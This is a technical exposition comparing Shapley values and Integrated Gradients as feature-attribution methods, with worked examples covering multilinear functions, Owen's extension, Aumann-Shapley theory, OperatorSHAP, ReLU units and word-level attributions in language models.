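A multilinear function is a constant plus a sum of products, each with a coefficient, in which no feature appears twice in the same product. Both methods explain a sum of functions by adding the attributions for each function, and both assign zero to a feature that a function does not contain. The agreement for single products therefore extends to every multilinear function. Adding any differentiable functions of single features preserves the agreement, so the methods also agree on x1³ + 3x2 + 5x1x2x3.

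Model A is multilinear, and its only interaction term is 4x1x3. Along the Integrated Gradients path, x1 rises by 3 while x3 averages 0.5, so x1 receives 4 × 3 × 0.5 = 6 from this term. Since x3 rises by 1 while x1 averages 1.5, x3 receives 4 × 1 × 1.5 = 6. Adding the 6 from 2x1 and the −2 from −x2 gives (12, −2, 6), which matches the Shapley values. If the baseline of x1 is 1 instead of 0, the same calculation gives (8, −2, 8), which also matches the Shapley values.

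In Sun and Sundararajan's procurement example, spending is quantity × price × exchange rate, which is also multilinear. Shapley values and IG both attribute about 8.6 of the increase in spending to quantity, 62.3 to price and 15.1 to exchange rate, for a total of 86.

For a multilinear model, the two methods agree for each baseline, so they also agree after averaging over many baselines. Expected gradients therefore converge to the Shapley values averaged over baselines, and the name GradientSHAP is accurate for these models.

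The agreement between the two methods on multilinear functions also saves computation. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, the gradient of a multilinear function of n features is a polynomial of degree at most n − 1, so Gauss–Legendre integration with n/2 points, rounded up, is exact. For 20 features, gradients at 10 points give the exact Shapley values, whereas the subset formula needs more than a million model outputs. However, few neural networks are multilinear.

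Sun and Sundararajan had already proved in 2011, six years before Integrated Gradients (IG) was named, that the two methods agree for every baseline and input if and only if the function is the sum of a multilinear function and an additive one. Feng and colleagues suspected that there were many other cases of agreement. No other function gives agreement for every baseline and input, but some do for a particular baseline. For example, x1²x2² is not such a sum, yet with a zero baseline both methods give each feature half of the output at any input. With the baseline (1, 0) and the input (2, 1), however, the Shapley value of x1 is 3/2 and its IG attribution is 7/6.

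### Owen's multilinear extension

Most models are not multilinear, but any of them can be turned into a multilinear function that has the same Shapley values. In the additive explanation model, each switch zi is either 0 or 1. Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, allowed values in between. For any value function v, he defined a function on the cube that is linear in each variable and equals v at the corners:

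V(z) = Σ v(S) × (product of zi for i in S) × (product of 1 − zi for i not in S)

The sum runs over all coalitions S. In *Resolution of Solutions and the Multilinear Extension of Cooperative Games*, Casajus and Huettner (2017) interpret zi as the probability that player i takes part. For a model, V(z) is the average output when each feature i is independently present with probability zi.

For Model A, the extension is V(z) = 1 + 6z1 − 2z2 + 12z1z3, which is the earlier formula for the corners with fractions allowed. If x1 and x3 are each present with probability 0.5 and x2 is absent, the four combinations of x1 and x3 are equally likely, and their outputs are 1, 7, 1 and 19. The average is 7, and the formula gives the same value, 1 + 3 + 3.

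Owen showed that the Shapley value is an integral along the diagonal of the cube, where all the probabilities are equal:

φi = ∫₀¹ [∂V/∂zi at the point (t, t, …, t)] dt

This is the IG formula for the function V, with all zeros as the baseline and all ones as the input. Each zi changes by 1, so the factor in front of the integral is 1. IG on Owen's extension therefore equals the Shapley value.

Casajus and Huettner's proof handles each coalition's dividend separately. For a coalition T with k members and dividend m(T), the corresponding term in V is m(T) times the product of the members' zi. On the diagonal, the derivative of this term with respect to one member's zi is m(T) × t^(k−1), which integrates to m(T)/k from t = 0 to t = 1. Each member therefore receives an equal share of the dividend, which is how the Shapley value divides it. In Model A, the interaction's derivative is 12t for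 both x1 and x3, so each receives 6.

Owen's result holds for any model. V is a polynomial even if f is a decision tree with jumps, so running IG on V gives the tree's Shapley values, whereas running it on the tree itself gives zeros. The result also holds for any of the three value functions described earlier, including the conditional expectation.

Shapley values can still take a lot of computation with this formula, because calculating the extension V exactly generally requires the outputs at all the corners. *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n²) Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) applies the formula to an exception, games in which v(S) is the probability that at least one member of S succeeds. If each member i succeeds independently with probability pᵢ, then v(S) is 1 minus the product of 1 − pᵢ over the members of S, and V is 1 minus the product of 1 − pᵢzᵢ over all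 members. With two members and probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the probability that at least one succeeds is 0.6. The Shapley values are 0.5 × (average of 1 − 0.2t) = 0.45 and 0.2 × (average of 1 − 0.5t) = 0.15.

In other cases, the user can estimate the integral by sampling. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the derivative at t is the feature's expected marginal contribution when every other feature is included with probability t. *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (2020) bases its estimator on this description. In *On Importance Sampling and Multilinear Extensions for Approximating Shapley Values*, Pollmann and Staudacher (2026) found that Owen sampling, a 2021 method, is biased and proposed unbiased alternatives.

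A fixed grid of probabilities can introduce bias. For f = x1x2x3 at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, the derivative with respect to each feature is t², and each Shapley value is 1/3. The trapezoidal rule with t = 0, 0.5 and 1 gives 0.375 on average, however many coalitions the user samples at each t. Drawing t uniformly at random from [0, 1] avoids this bias.

### Random absence and uniform scaling

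To compare the two methods on a real model, it helps to write the model in the same variables. Let F(z) be the model's output when each feature i has moved a fraction zi of the way from its baseline value to its actual value. For Model B, the two functions are

- V(z) = 1 + 6z1 − 2z2 + 12z1z3
- F(z) = 1 + 6z1 − 2z2 + 12z1z3²

Both methods integrate a gradient along the same diagonal from all zeros to all ones. Baseline Shapley uses the gradient of V, and IG uses the gradient of F. V and F are equal at the corners but can differ everywhere else.

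At t = 0.5, V averages over inputs in which each feature is randomly present or absent, while F takes a single input in which every feature is halfway between its baseline and actual values. For a photograph with a black baseline, V averages over copies in which about half the pixels, chosen at random, are blacked out, while F takes one copy at half brightness.

In Model B, this changes how much x1 gains from the interaction. At t = 0.5, if x3 is randomly present, it is 1 or 0 with equal probability, so switching on x1 adds 12 or 0 through the interaction, an average of 6. With uniform scaling, x3 is 0.5 and its square is 0.25, so the interaction adds to the output at a rate of 3 per unit of z1. Along the diagonal, the rate for x1 is 12t with random presence and 12t² with uniform scaling, and these average 6 and 4. For x3, the rates are 12t and 24t², which average 6 and 8.

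For a multilinear function, the average output over the random inputs equals the output at the average input, because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. If every feature is present with probability t, the average input is the point at fraction t on IG's line. V and F are then the same function, which gives a second, shorter proof that the methods agree.

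For a nonlinear function of one feature, V and F can have different slopes and still give equal attributions. For x1² at x1 = 3 with a zero baseline, V is 9t and F is 9t², so the slopes are 9 and 18t. These differ except at t = 1/2, but both average 9 from t = 0 to t = 1, so both methods attribute 9 to x1.

The agreement also requires the straight line, even in a multilinear model. Sun and Sundararajan proved that, in such a model, any path on which no feature moves backwards gives the same attributions as some weighted average over orders. For example, the earlier path on which x3 follows α² gives Model A the attributions (10, −2, 8). An average over orders gives the same result if x3 joins before x1 with probability 1/3 instead of 1/2. According to a review of *The multilinear extension and the coalition structure value* (1993), Kalai and Samet used Owen's technique for the weighted Shapley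 value, which divides each dividend in proportion to fixed weights. Here, the weights are 1 for x1 and 2 for x3.

### Splitting features into parts

Sundararajan and Najmi describe another connection, which uses the model itself rather than the replacement function in Owen's result. They split each feature into m parts, each of which moves the feature by 1/m of its total change. They then calculate the Shapley values of all n × m parts and add up the values of each feature's parts. With m = 1, this is Baseline Shapley. As m grows, the result approaches IG if the model is smooth.

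For Model B, the calculation is short. One part of x1 raises x1 by 3/m. This adds 6/m through the term 2x1 and (12/m) × x3² through the interaction. The value of x3 at that moment is J/m, where J is the number of its parts that came earlier in the order. The part of x1 is equally likely to be in any position relative to the m parts of x3, so J is equally likely to be 0, 1, …, m. The average of (J/m)² is then (2m + 1)/(6m). Adding up the m parts of x1 gives

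φ1 = 6 + 12(2m + 1)/(6m) = 10 + 2/m

For example, with m = 2, x3 is equally likely to be 0, 0.5 or 1. The interaction then gives x1 a total of 0, 3 or 12, with an average of 5, so x1 receives 11.

| Parts per feature | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Baseline Shapley) | 12 | −2 | 6 |
| 2 | 11 | −2 | 7 |
| 10 | 10.2 | −2 | 7.8 |
| 100 | 10.02 | −2 | 7.98 |
| Limit (IG) | 10 | −2 | 8 |

In Model A, x3 is not squared, and the average of J/m is 1/2 for every m, so the attributions stay at (12, −2, 6) however finely the user splits the features.

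Each order of the parts describes a walk through the box from the baseline to the input, where each step moves one feature closer to its actual value. If each feature has only one part, the walk follows the edges of the box. As the number of parts grows, a random order mixes the features' steps, so all the features advance at roughly the same pace and the walk stays close to the diagonal.

For example, when half of the steps of x1 and x3 combined are complete, x1 has on average covered half of its change. The standard deviation of this fraction is 0.5 with one part per feature, about 0.115 with 10 parts and about 0.035 with 100. It shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√m as the number of parts per feature, m, grows. In the limit, all the walks follow the diagonal, which is IG's straight line.

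Owen's formula also shows how the two methods are related at any m. Suppose that each part is present with probability t. A feature's value is then set by the share of its parts that are present, which has a mean of t and a variance of t(1 − t)/m. In Model B, the average of x3² is therefore

t² + t(1 − t)/m

When m = 1, this expression equals t, the average for a feature that is either fully present or absent. As m grows, the second term approaches zero, leaving t², the value that IG uses. Averaging 12 times the expression over t gives 4 + 2/m, the amount that x1 received from the interaction above.

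The limit requires a smooth model. If a model has only one feature and its output jumps from 0 to 12 when that feature is halfway to its actual value, one of the parts always crosses the jump. The Shapley values of the parts then sum to 12 for every m, but IG gives zero. If the model has a continuous gradient, the sums converge to IG. This is because the averages over randomly present parts are Bernstein polynomials, and by a standard theorem their gradients converge to the model's gradient.

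### The Aumann-Shapley method

Aumann and Shapley's theory of games with a continuum of players begins where the splitting ends. Each player is too small to affect the outcome noticeably, and a large random sample of players has almost the same composition as the whole population. The theory therefore considers "perfect" samples, which contain the same fraction t of every kind of player. Liu and colleagues write the value of a tiny player ds as

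∫₀¹ [v(tI + ds) − v(tI)] dt

where I is the set of all players and tI is a perfect sample. This is the player's marginal contribution to a perfect sample, averaged over all sample sizes.

In a model, the tiny players are small parts of each feature's change from the baseline to the input. A perfect sample of these players contains the same fraction of every feature's change, so it corresponds to a point on the straight line from the baseline to the input. Adding up the contributions of all the parts of feature i gives the feature's total change times the average of the model's gradient with respect to that feature along the line. Sarpong and Commey note that this Aumann-Shapley charge is exactly the IG formula.

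Sundararajan and Najmi match both methods to rules for sharing costs. IG generalises the Aumann-Shapley method, and Baseline Shapley generalises the Shapley-Shubik method, which averages over orders in which each participant's whole demand arrives at once. A cost-sharing problem has a baseline of zero, non-negative demands, and a cost that never falls when demand rises. An attribution problem does not have these restrictions, so a feature's share can be negative.

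Liu and colleagues call IG's line a shortcut compared with the paths of the Shapley value and warn that it may give inaccurate attributions for individual features. Their warning is correct if the aim is to estimate the Shapley values of whole features. But for a smooth model, IG's attribution to a feature is also the exact limit of the total Shapley value of its parts, as every feature is split into smaller and smaller parts. The difference therefore comes from whether the players are whole features or their parts, not from an error in IG's calculation.

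*Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) uses the splitting to explain counterfactuals, which are changes to an input that would lead to a different decision. It splits the features in each interaction into small steps and divides the interaction's dividend according to the steps' Shapley values. Each feature gets an equal share when there is one step per feature, and the shares approach IG's as the number of steps grows. The output depends only on how many steps each feature has taken, so two features with 10 steps each require 121 grid points instead of about a million coalitions.

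On a data set of German credit applications, dividing interactions this way changed the ranking of features in 12.3 per cent of cases. On heart disease data, an equal split gave a positive contribution to a cholesterol feature that lowers the score, while Aumann-SHAP gave it a negative one. Belahcen and Mussard call the positive sign an error, but that judgement depends on treating the steps, rather than the whole features, as the players.

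Unequal shares come entirely from the model's outputs at intermediate inputs, which may not exist for a categorical feature. When they don't, Belahcen and Mussard use a weighted average of the outputs at the two endpoints. Treating every feature in an interaction this way makes the interaction multilinear, and each feature receives an equal share regardless of the number of steps.

### OperatorSHAP: inputs that are functions

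A neural operator is a network that maps one function to another, such as the current temperature at every point on a metal plate to the temperatures an hour later. It accepts measurements on any grid. Ordinary Shapley values, however, depend on the grid because each grid point is a player, so halving the spacing along a line doubles the number of players.

*OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats every point in space as an infinitely small player. The attribution becomes a density, and integrating it over a region gives that region's share. Splitting here divides space into smaller regions, whereas in Model B it divided each feature's change into smaller steps.

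The game uses smooth, overlapping masks that cover the space and add up to one at every point. A coalition is a region S, and each mask is activated in proportion to how much of it lies in S. A mask that is 40 per cent inside S therefore contributes 40 per cent of its part of the change from the baseline to the input. If the network is differentiable, its output is a smooth function of these proportions. Aumann and Shapley's theory then gives a unique value as an integral along the diagonal, where all the proportions equal t.

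Since the masks add up to one, the input function at that point is a fraction t of the way from the baseline to its actual form. The result is the IG formula with functions in place of lists of numbers, and the masks' shares again add up to the total change in output. Stiller and colleagues prove that the Fourier neural operator, a common type, meets the conditions if its activation functions are smooth.

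According to the theory, the Shapley values for finer and finer divisions of the space also converge to this value. Strictly, this applies to one fixed set of masks, but Stiller and colleagues use separate masks for each grid because this works best in practice. They train a second neural operator, the explainer, on coalitions from grids of different sizes, using the Kernel SHAP weights. The explainer then produces the density for a new prediction in a single run.

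The tests used ten data sets based on physical equations and two on flow around objects. The table gives the median correlation between the attributions and reference Shapley values for two of the equations. The Burgers equation is a simple model of fluid flow, and the shallow water equations describe waves.

| Grid points | Burgers, IG | Burgers, OperatorSHAP | Shallow water, IG | Shallow water, OperatorSHAP |
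|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.729 | 0.996 |
| 256 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.915 | 0.964 |
| 1,024 | 0.958 | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.923 |

Stiller and colleagues report that IG performed similarly to OperatorSHAP on most of the equations, and attribute this to the games being close to additive. For the shallow water equations, IG was much closer to the Shapley values with 256 points than with 64, as expected from the splitting argument. The correlations with 1,024 points do not continue this trend, but the reference Shapley values are themselves estimates from 300,000 model runs and are probably less accurate for so many players.

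For linear equations, the exact density is known and doesn't need to be estimated. The explainer matched it for the heat equation. For the advection equation, which moves a pattern at a constant speed, the density should be concentrated where the pattern came from. The explainer put a spike there, but a larger one at the location of the prediction. Stiller and colleagues traced the larger spike to connections in the explained network that pass the local input directly to the output, so the explanation had revealed a flaw in the network.

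Training the explainer takes a lot of compute. It must produce about 11,000 to 370,000 explanations before its total compute falls below that of the classical Shapley estimators, depending on the equation and the estimator.

Stiller and colleagues also explained a yes-or-no output: whether the prediction is closer to its value for the actual input than to its value for the baseline. This output jumps between 0 and 1, so IG gives zero everywhere. OperatorSHAP is trained on the explained model's outputs for coalitions, so it doesn't need that model's gradient. With 64 grid points, its attributions had a correlation of about 0.99 with the reference Shapley values for both equations in the table. An Aumann-Shapley value can still exist for such an output, but the theory no longer guarantees that the Shapley values on finer grids converge to it.

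## When the two methods give different answers

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients (IG) agree for every baseline and input only if a model is a sum of multilinear and single-feature terms. Other models contain interactions that the two methods can divide differently among the features. For polynomials, the exponents determine the size of the difference. For neural networks, much of the difference comes from units that switch on or off between the baseline and the input.

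### Products of powers

Take a single term with a zero baseline:

f = c × x1^a1 × x2^a2 × … × xn^an

All the exponents are positive, and A is their sum. The gradient for feature i is ai × f/xi. At fraction α of the line from the baseline to the input, every feature has α times its final value, so f has α^A times its final value. The gradient there is ai × α^(A−1) × f(input)/xi. Multiplying by xi and integrating α^(A−1) from 0 to 1, which gives 1/A, leaves

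φi = (ai / A) × f(input)

IG divides the total among the features in proportion to their exponents, because all the features grow by the same percentage at each step along the line. In x1x3², a 1 per cent rise in x3 raises the product by about 2 per cent and a 1 per cent rise in x1 raises it by 1 per cent, so x3 gets twice as much credit as x1 at every step.

The Shapley value divides the term equally among its n features, whatever their exponents, because the term is zero at every corner where any of those features is absent and so forms a single dividend. The two methods agree on a product when its exponents are equal, as in x1²x2², and disagree otherwise.

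In Model B, the interaction 4x1x3² is worth 12 units at the input (3, 2, 1). IG gives 4 units to x1 and 8 to x3, whereas the Shapley value gives 6 to each. Other exponents on x3 change only the IG attributions, because x3 is either 0 or 1 at every corner:

| Exponent of x3 | IG for x1 | IG for x2 | IG for x3 | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 14 | −2 | 4 | (12, −2, 6) |
| 1 (Model A) | 12 | −2 | 6 | (12, −2, 6) |
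| 2 (Model B) | 10 | −2 | 8 | (12, −2, 6) |
| 5 | 8 | −2 | 10 | (12, −2, 6) |
| 11 | 7 | −2 | 11 | (12, −2, 6) |

Whether this sensitivity is useful depends on what x3 measures. If x3 is the dose of a drug, the five models make different predictions for patients on half a dose, and an explanation that is identical for all five misses that difference. If x3 records whether a person smokes, values between 0 and 1 never occur, so the models make the same prediction for every possible person, yet IG explains them differently.

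IG also depends on the scale on which a feature is recorded. Suppose the data contain w = x3² instead of x3, as when a table lists a circle's area instead of its radius. Model B becomes 1 + 2x1 − x2 + 4x1w, which has the same form as Model A. Its predictions stay the same, but the IG attributions change from (10, −2, 8) to (12, −2, 6). Baseline Shapley gives (12, −2, 6) in both cases because recoding one feature does not change the outputs at the corners.

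### Other baselines and the distance to the input

A Taylor expansion rewrites a smooth function as a sum of products, in which each factor is a power of a feature's change from the baseline. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves that IG splits each product among its features using the exponent rule. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) adds that expected gradients average the resulting shares over the baselines.

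The expansion explains why x1²x2² gives equal attributions with a zero baseline but not with the baseline (1, 0). Let d1 and d2 be the changes from (1, 0). The function is then

(1 + d1)²d2² = d2² + 2d1d2² + d1²d2²

At the input (2, 1), both changes are 1 and the three terms equal 1, 2 and 1. The two methods split only the middle term differently, because its exponents are unequal. IG gives x1 one third of the middle term and half of the last, for a total of 7/6. The Shapley value gives x1 half of both terms, for a total of 3/2.

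For a term βx1x2², Feng and colleagues derive both attributions for any baseline. Subtracting their formulas shows that the Shapley value of x1 exceeds its IG attribution by

β × (change in x1) × (change in x2)² / 6

In Model B the disagreement is 4 × 3 × 1/6 = 2, the difference between 12 and 10. Halving both changes divides the disagreement by eight. The same holds approximately for any smooth model when the baseline is close to the input, because terms with a total exponent of one or two never cause disagreement. A nearby baseline therefore tends to make the methods agree, although it also changes what the attributions measure.

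### The cube of a sum

Sundararajan and Najmi compare the methods on (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1) with a zero baseline. The output is 216. Multiplying out the cube gives four terms, and each method divides them as follows:

| Term | Value | IG, x1 | IG, x2 | Shapley, x1 | Shapley, x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1³ | 125 | 125 | 0 | 125 | 0 |
| 3x1²x2 | 75 | 50 | 25 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 3x1x2² | 15 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
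| x2³ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 216 | 180 | 36 | 170 | 46 |

The IG attributions have the same 5:1 ratio as the feature values. The model uses only the sum x1 + x2, so a unit of either feature has the same effect, and IG attributes 36 to each of the six units. The Shapley value attributes 46 to each unit of x2 but 34 to each unit of x1. Sundararajan and Najmi call the IG result "a bit more principled".

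The Shapley values are reasonable if each feature can only be wholly present or wholly absent. For example, x1 and x2 might be two shipments that a firm can accept or refuse. Accepting x2 adds 1 to the output if it comes before x1 and 216 − 125 = 91 if it comes after, so its Shapley value is the average, 46. If the firm can instead order single units, there are six features of one unit each. By symmetry, each unit has a Shapley value of 36, so the five units of x1 receive 180 in total, the same as under IG.

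### Minimum and maximum

The two methods disagree more on the minimum of two features. At the input (1, 3) with a zero baseline, the points on the line are (α, 3α), so the minimum is always x1. Its gradient is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2, so the IG attributions are (1, 0). At the corners (1, 0) and (0, 3) the minimum is zero, so whichever feature is added last raises the output from 0 to 1, and the Shapley values are (1/2, 1/2).

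A workshop with one bicycle frame and three pairs of wheels can build one bicycle. More wheels would not help, and the workshop would run out of frames first at any scale, so there is a case for crediting the frame alone. But the workshop also needed wheels to build the bicycle, and an explanation that gives them zero credit hides this. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced the example for (1, 3), consider it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer.

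IG is unstable when the two features are nearly equal. At (2.99, 3), it attributes the whole 2.99 to x1, but at (3.01, 3), it attributes the whole 3 to x2 and nothing to x1. Increasing x1 by 0.02 removes all its credit, even though the minimum never falls when x1 rises. The Shapley values change only from 1.495 each to 1.5 each.

When the input is exactly (3, 3), the gradient does not exist anywhere on the line, and the attributions depend on how the network calculates the minimum. A ReLU network can express it as x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2) or as x2 − ReLU(x2 − x1). Software usually sets the gradient of ReLU at zero to 0. The first version then gives all 3 units to x1, and the second gives them to x2.

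The February 2020 preprint of Sundararajan and Najmi gives Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5 for the minimum at (5, 1), but these do not follow from the preprint's own definition. With a zero baseline, the minimum is zero whenever either feature is absent, so both values are 1/2. The printed values result from leaving absent features out of the minimum instead of setting them to zero. The output is then 5 with x1 alone, 1 with x2 alone and 1 with both, so x2 receives the average of 1 and −4. The printed values fit the preprint's interpretation that x1 pushes the minimum up and x2 pulls it down, but they come from a different value function.

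For the maximum at (1, 3), IG gives (0, 3). The Shapley values are (1/2, 5/2), because x1 raises the maximum by 1 if it is added first and by 0 if it is added last. The minimum and the maximum add up to x1 + x2, which is additive, so the differences between the methods cancel. Feng and colleagues print x1 + x2 > 0 as the condition for x1 to receive all the credit for the maximum. With a zero baseline, the condition should be x1 > x2, since the printed one would give both features full credit at (1, 3).

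### ReLU networks

The minimum and maximum matter because ReLU networks compute such functions easily, for example max(x1, x2) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). The two methods give different answers even for the single unit ReLU(x1 − x2). At (3, 1) with a zero baseline, its output is 2. The unit is on along the whole line from the baseline to the input, so IG gives (3, −1). For the Shapley values, the output is 3 with x1 alone and 0 with x2 alone. Adding x2 after x1 lowers the output by 1, but adding x2 first changes nothing because the unit is still off. Averaging over the two orders gives (2.5, −0.5).

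A unit in the first layer receives a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. If this sum is positive at every corner, it is positive throughout the box, and the unit is a linear function there. If it is negative at every corner, the unit contributes nothing. The methods agree in both cases, so they can disagree over a first-layer unit only if its sum is positive at some corners and negative at others. In deeper layers, a unit's inputs are nonlinear functions of the features, so the signs at the corners don't determine the sign inside the box.

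When the two methods disagree on such a unit, IG divides the unit's change in output in proportion to each feature's contribution to the sum. For the earlier unit ReLU(2x1 + x2 − 2) at (1, 1), IG therefore gives 2/3 to x1 and 1/3 to x2, the same as Deep SHAP, whereas the Shapley values are 1/2 each.

### Merging features

Shapley values can depend on what counts as one feature, even when the model stays the same. For x1x2x3 at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, each feature's Shapley value is 1/3, so x1 and x2 together receive 2/3. If the user joins x1 and x2 into a single feature, the output is 1 when the pair and x3 are both present and 0 otherwise, so each receives 1/2.

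IG gives the pair 2/3 in both cases because its two members move together along the line anyway, and their attributions add up to the contribution of their joint movement. If z is the fraction of the change completed, the merged model is z12² × z3, where z12 applies to the pair. By the exponent rule, the pair receives 2/3 and x3 receives 1/3. Model B's interaction, 12z1z3², has the same form, with x3 acting like two identical features merged into one.

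The Shapley value of a group of features merged into one player is not, in general, the sum of the features' separate Shapley values, because each interaction's dividend is split equally among the players involved. Suppose an interaction involves k features, g of which belong to the group. They receive g/k of the dividend as separate players, and the group receives 1/(k − g + 1) as one player. These shares are equal if g = 1 or g = k, and otherwise the merged share is smaller. For example, if 100 pixels interact jointly with one other pixel, they receive 100/101 of the dividend as separate players but only 1/2 as a merged patch.

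Merging any two features in Model A makes no difference, because its only interaction is between two features. For example, merging x1 and x2 gives the pair 10, the sum of their separate attributions, 12 and −2.

After merging, a user may still want to divide the group's share among its members. The Owen value does this by considering only orders in which the members of a group arrive consecutively. For x1x2x3 with x1 and x2 grouped, it gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, the same numbers that Deep SHAP produces for a network that first multiplies x1 by x2.

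### Different descriptions of the same group

*Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) studies features that describe the same thing in several ways, as is common in finance. For example, a lender can record the number of payments under three months late and the number over three months late, or the total number of late payments and the number over three months late. Both pairs contain the same information, so one would expect each pair, taken as a group, to receive the same attribution.

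Their example is the logistic model σ(−10 + x1 + 2x2 + x3), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns the sum s into a probability. Here x1 counts the shorter delays, x2 counts the longer ones and x3 is another feature. In terms of the total t = x1 + x2, the same model is σ(−10 + t + x2 + x3). At (0, 40, 20) with a zero baseline, the probability rises from almost 0 to almost 1. The two late-payment features together receive the following shares:

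| How the late payments are recorded | Baseline Shapley | IG |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter delays and longer delays | 1/2 | 4/5 |
| Total and longer delays | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| One merged feature | 1/2 | 4/5 |

In the first version, either x2 or x3 alone is enough to bring the probability close to 1, so whichever is added first gets all the credit, and each has a Shapley value of about 1/2. In the other version, any one of three features is enough, and two of the three belong to the group. IG assigns credit in proportion to each feature's contribution to the increase in the weighted sum, which is 100 in total, with 80 from late payments.

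*Why Groups Matter* proves that a reversible linear recoding within a group of features never changes IG's total for the group but can change Baseline Shapley's. Summed Shapley values can change when the recoding mixes several features. If the group is merged into a single feature, however, its Shapley value stays the same under any reversible recoding, linear or not, because the group is always either wholly present or wholly absent. IG can change when a single feature is put on a nonlinear scale.

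### From embedding dimensions to words

This matters for language models, where each word enters the network as an embedding of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Adding up the IG attributions of these numbers gives one attribution for the word. This sum is the dot product of the embedding's change from the baseline and the average gradient, so it does not depend on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the embedding space, and adjusting the network to match, would change the attributions of individual dimensions but not those of the words.

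Shapley explanations normally treat each word as one player, which is either present with its full embedding or absent. Treating each embedding dimension as a player and summing the results for each word would generally give different values. It would also require running the model on vectors that mix coordinates from the word and the baseline, and such vectors may not represent anything.

The two methods no longer always agree on multilinear functions when the players are words instead of coordinates. Suppose a model multiplies two coordinates of word P by one coordinate of word Q, and all three equal 1. The function is multilinear in the coordinates, and IG and coordinate-level Shapley values both give P a total of 2/3. Shapley values with words as players give P only 1/2. An attention layer, the part of a language model that passes information between words, produces roughly this kind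 of product when it multiplies the similarity of two words' vectors by the content of one of them. Word-level SHAP values and summed IG attributions can therefore differ even when both are calculated correctly.

The same applies when a tokeniser, which cuts text into pieces for the model, splits a word in two. The word's total Shapley value can depend on whether the user treats it as one player or two, but its total under IG does not.

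Van Liere and van Leeuwen describe a method, Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley, that connects the two ways of moving features through an adjustable step size. It equals Baseline Shapley when the step size is one, and IG when the step size is the number of features.

### Simulations with fitted networks

To see how far apart the methods are in practice, Feng and colleagues fitted ReLU networks to artificial data in 2022. Besides the additive function described earlier, they used one with several kinds of interaction:

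f = x1 + x2 + … + x8 + x1x2 + 0.5x3x4² + 2 max(x5, x6) + 1.5|x7 + x8|

As before, there were 10,000 data points and 100 explained inputs. The features were independent and uniform between −1 and 2, the noise had a variance of 0.25, and the baseline for every feature was the midpoint, 0.5.

For the original function, the two methods agree exactly on x1 and x2 and differ on the other features. For the fitted network, they also differ on x1, which only imperfections in the fit can explain. The differences for the remaining features are not substantially larger than for the original function. In the additive example, the differences are similar in size for x1, x2 and x3, smaller for x5 and much smaller for x4. Feng and colleagues conclude that the differences are "not excessively big", but show them only as histograms.

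For 0.5x3x4², the formula above gives an average absolute difference between the two methods of about 0.05 and a maximum of 0.28. For 2 max(x5, x6), the absolute difference is the smaller of the two features' absolute changes if both changes have the same sign, and zero otherwise. It averages 0.25 and can reach 1.5. The separate linear term x5 contributes 0.75 on average in absolute value, so the methods nearly agree on the smooth interaction, but their average difference on the maximum is a third of that contribution.

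The midpoint baseline also limits the differences, since no feature can be more than 1.5 away from it. With a baseline of −1 for every feature, a feature could be as far as 3 away, and the largest possible difference for 0.5x3x4² would be 2.25, eight times as large as with the midpoint. The experiment had only eight independent features and no interaction among more than two of them, so it provides little evidence about large networks.

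In Stiller and colleagues' 2026 tests on physical equations, IG often correlated closely with the reference Shapley values, but highly correlated attributions can still differ in size. For Model B, the attributions (10, −2, 8) and (12, −2, 6) have a correlation of about 0.96, although x3's share is a third larger in the first.

### Separating interactions from individual effects

A disagreement is easier to interpret if the explanation reports interactions separately. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* does this for any attribution method by explaining the attributions themselves. It treats the attribution of feature i as the value function of a new game whose players are the other features. The individual effect of i is its attribution when all the other features are at their baseline. The Shapley value of feature j in this game, called a meta-attribution, is the amount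 that j's presence adds to the attribution of i. The individual effect and the meta-attributions add up to i's original attribution.

The paper's example is the function x1 + x1x2² with a zero baseline. Under both methods, the individual effect of x1 is x1 and that of x2 is 0. The methods differ in how they divide the interaction I = x1x2². IG adds I/3 to the attribution of x1 and 2I/3 to that of x2, while Shapley values add I/2 to each.

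Applied to Model B, the same procedure gives:

| Part of the attribution | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual effect, both methods | 6 | −2 | 0 |
| Interaction, IG | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Interaction, Shapley | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The methods disagree only about how to divide the 12 units that x1 and x3 produce jointly. They always agree on individual effects, because when only one feature differs from its baseline value, both methods assign the whole change in output to that feature.

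Older techniques separate the two parts less cleanly. Integrated Hessians, for example, applies IG to IG's own attributions. For x1 + x1x2², this assigns x2 an individual effect of 4I/9, although x2 changes nothing on its own. In Model B, x3 would also have an individual effect of 5.33. The error arises because the second application varies both features again, whereas the meta-attribution keeps feature i at its actual value and varies only the others.

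Meta-attributions based on IG are directional, since x3 receives 8 units through x1 while x1 receives only 4 through x3. This asymmetry comes from the exponent rule, so recording x3² instead of x3 would remove it. It does not mean that one feature causes the other.

The same contrast appears when an explanation assigns credit to pairs of features. Sum of Powers, a method from *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023), divides an interaction among more than two features between its pairs according to the features' exponents. For x1x2x3², the pair (x1, x2) gets 1/4 of the credit, and each pair that includes x3 gets 3/8. The Shapley-Taylor index, which is based on Shapley values, gives each pair 1/3. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* proves that adding the meta-attributions in both directions gives Sum of Powers if the underlying method is IG, and the Shapley-Taylor index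 if it is the Shapley value.

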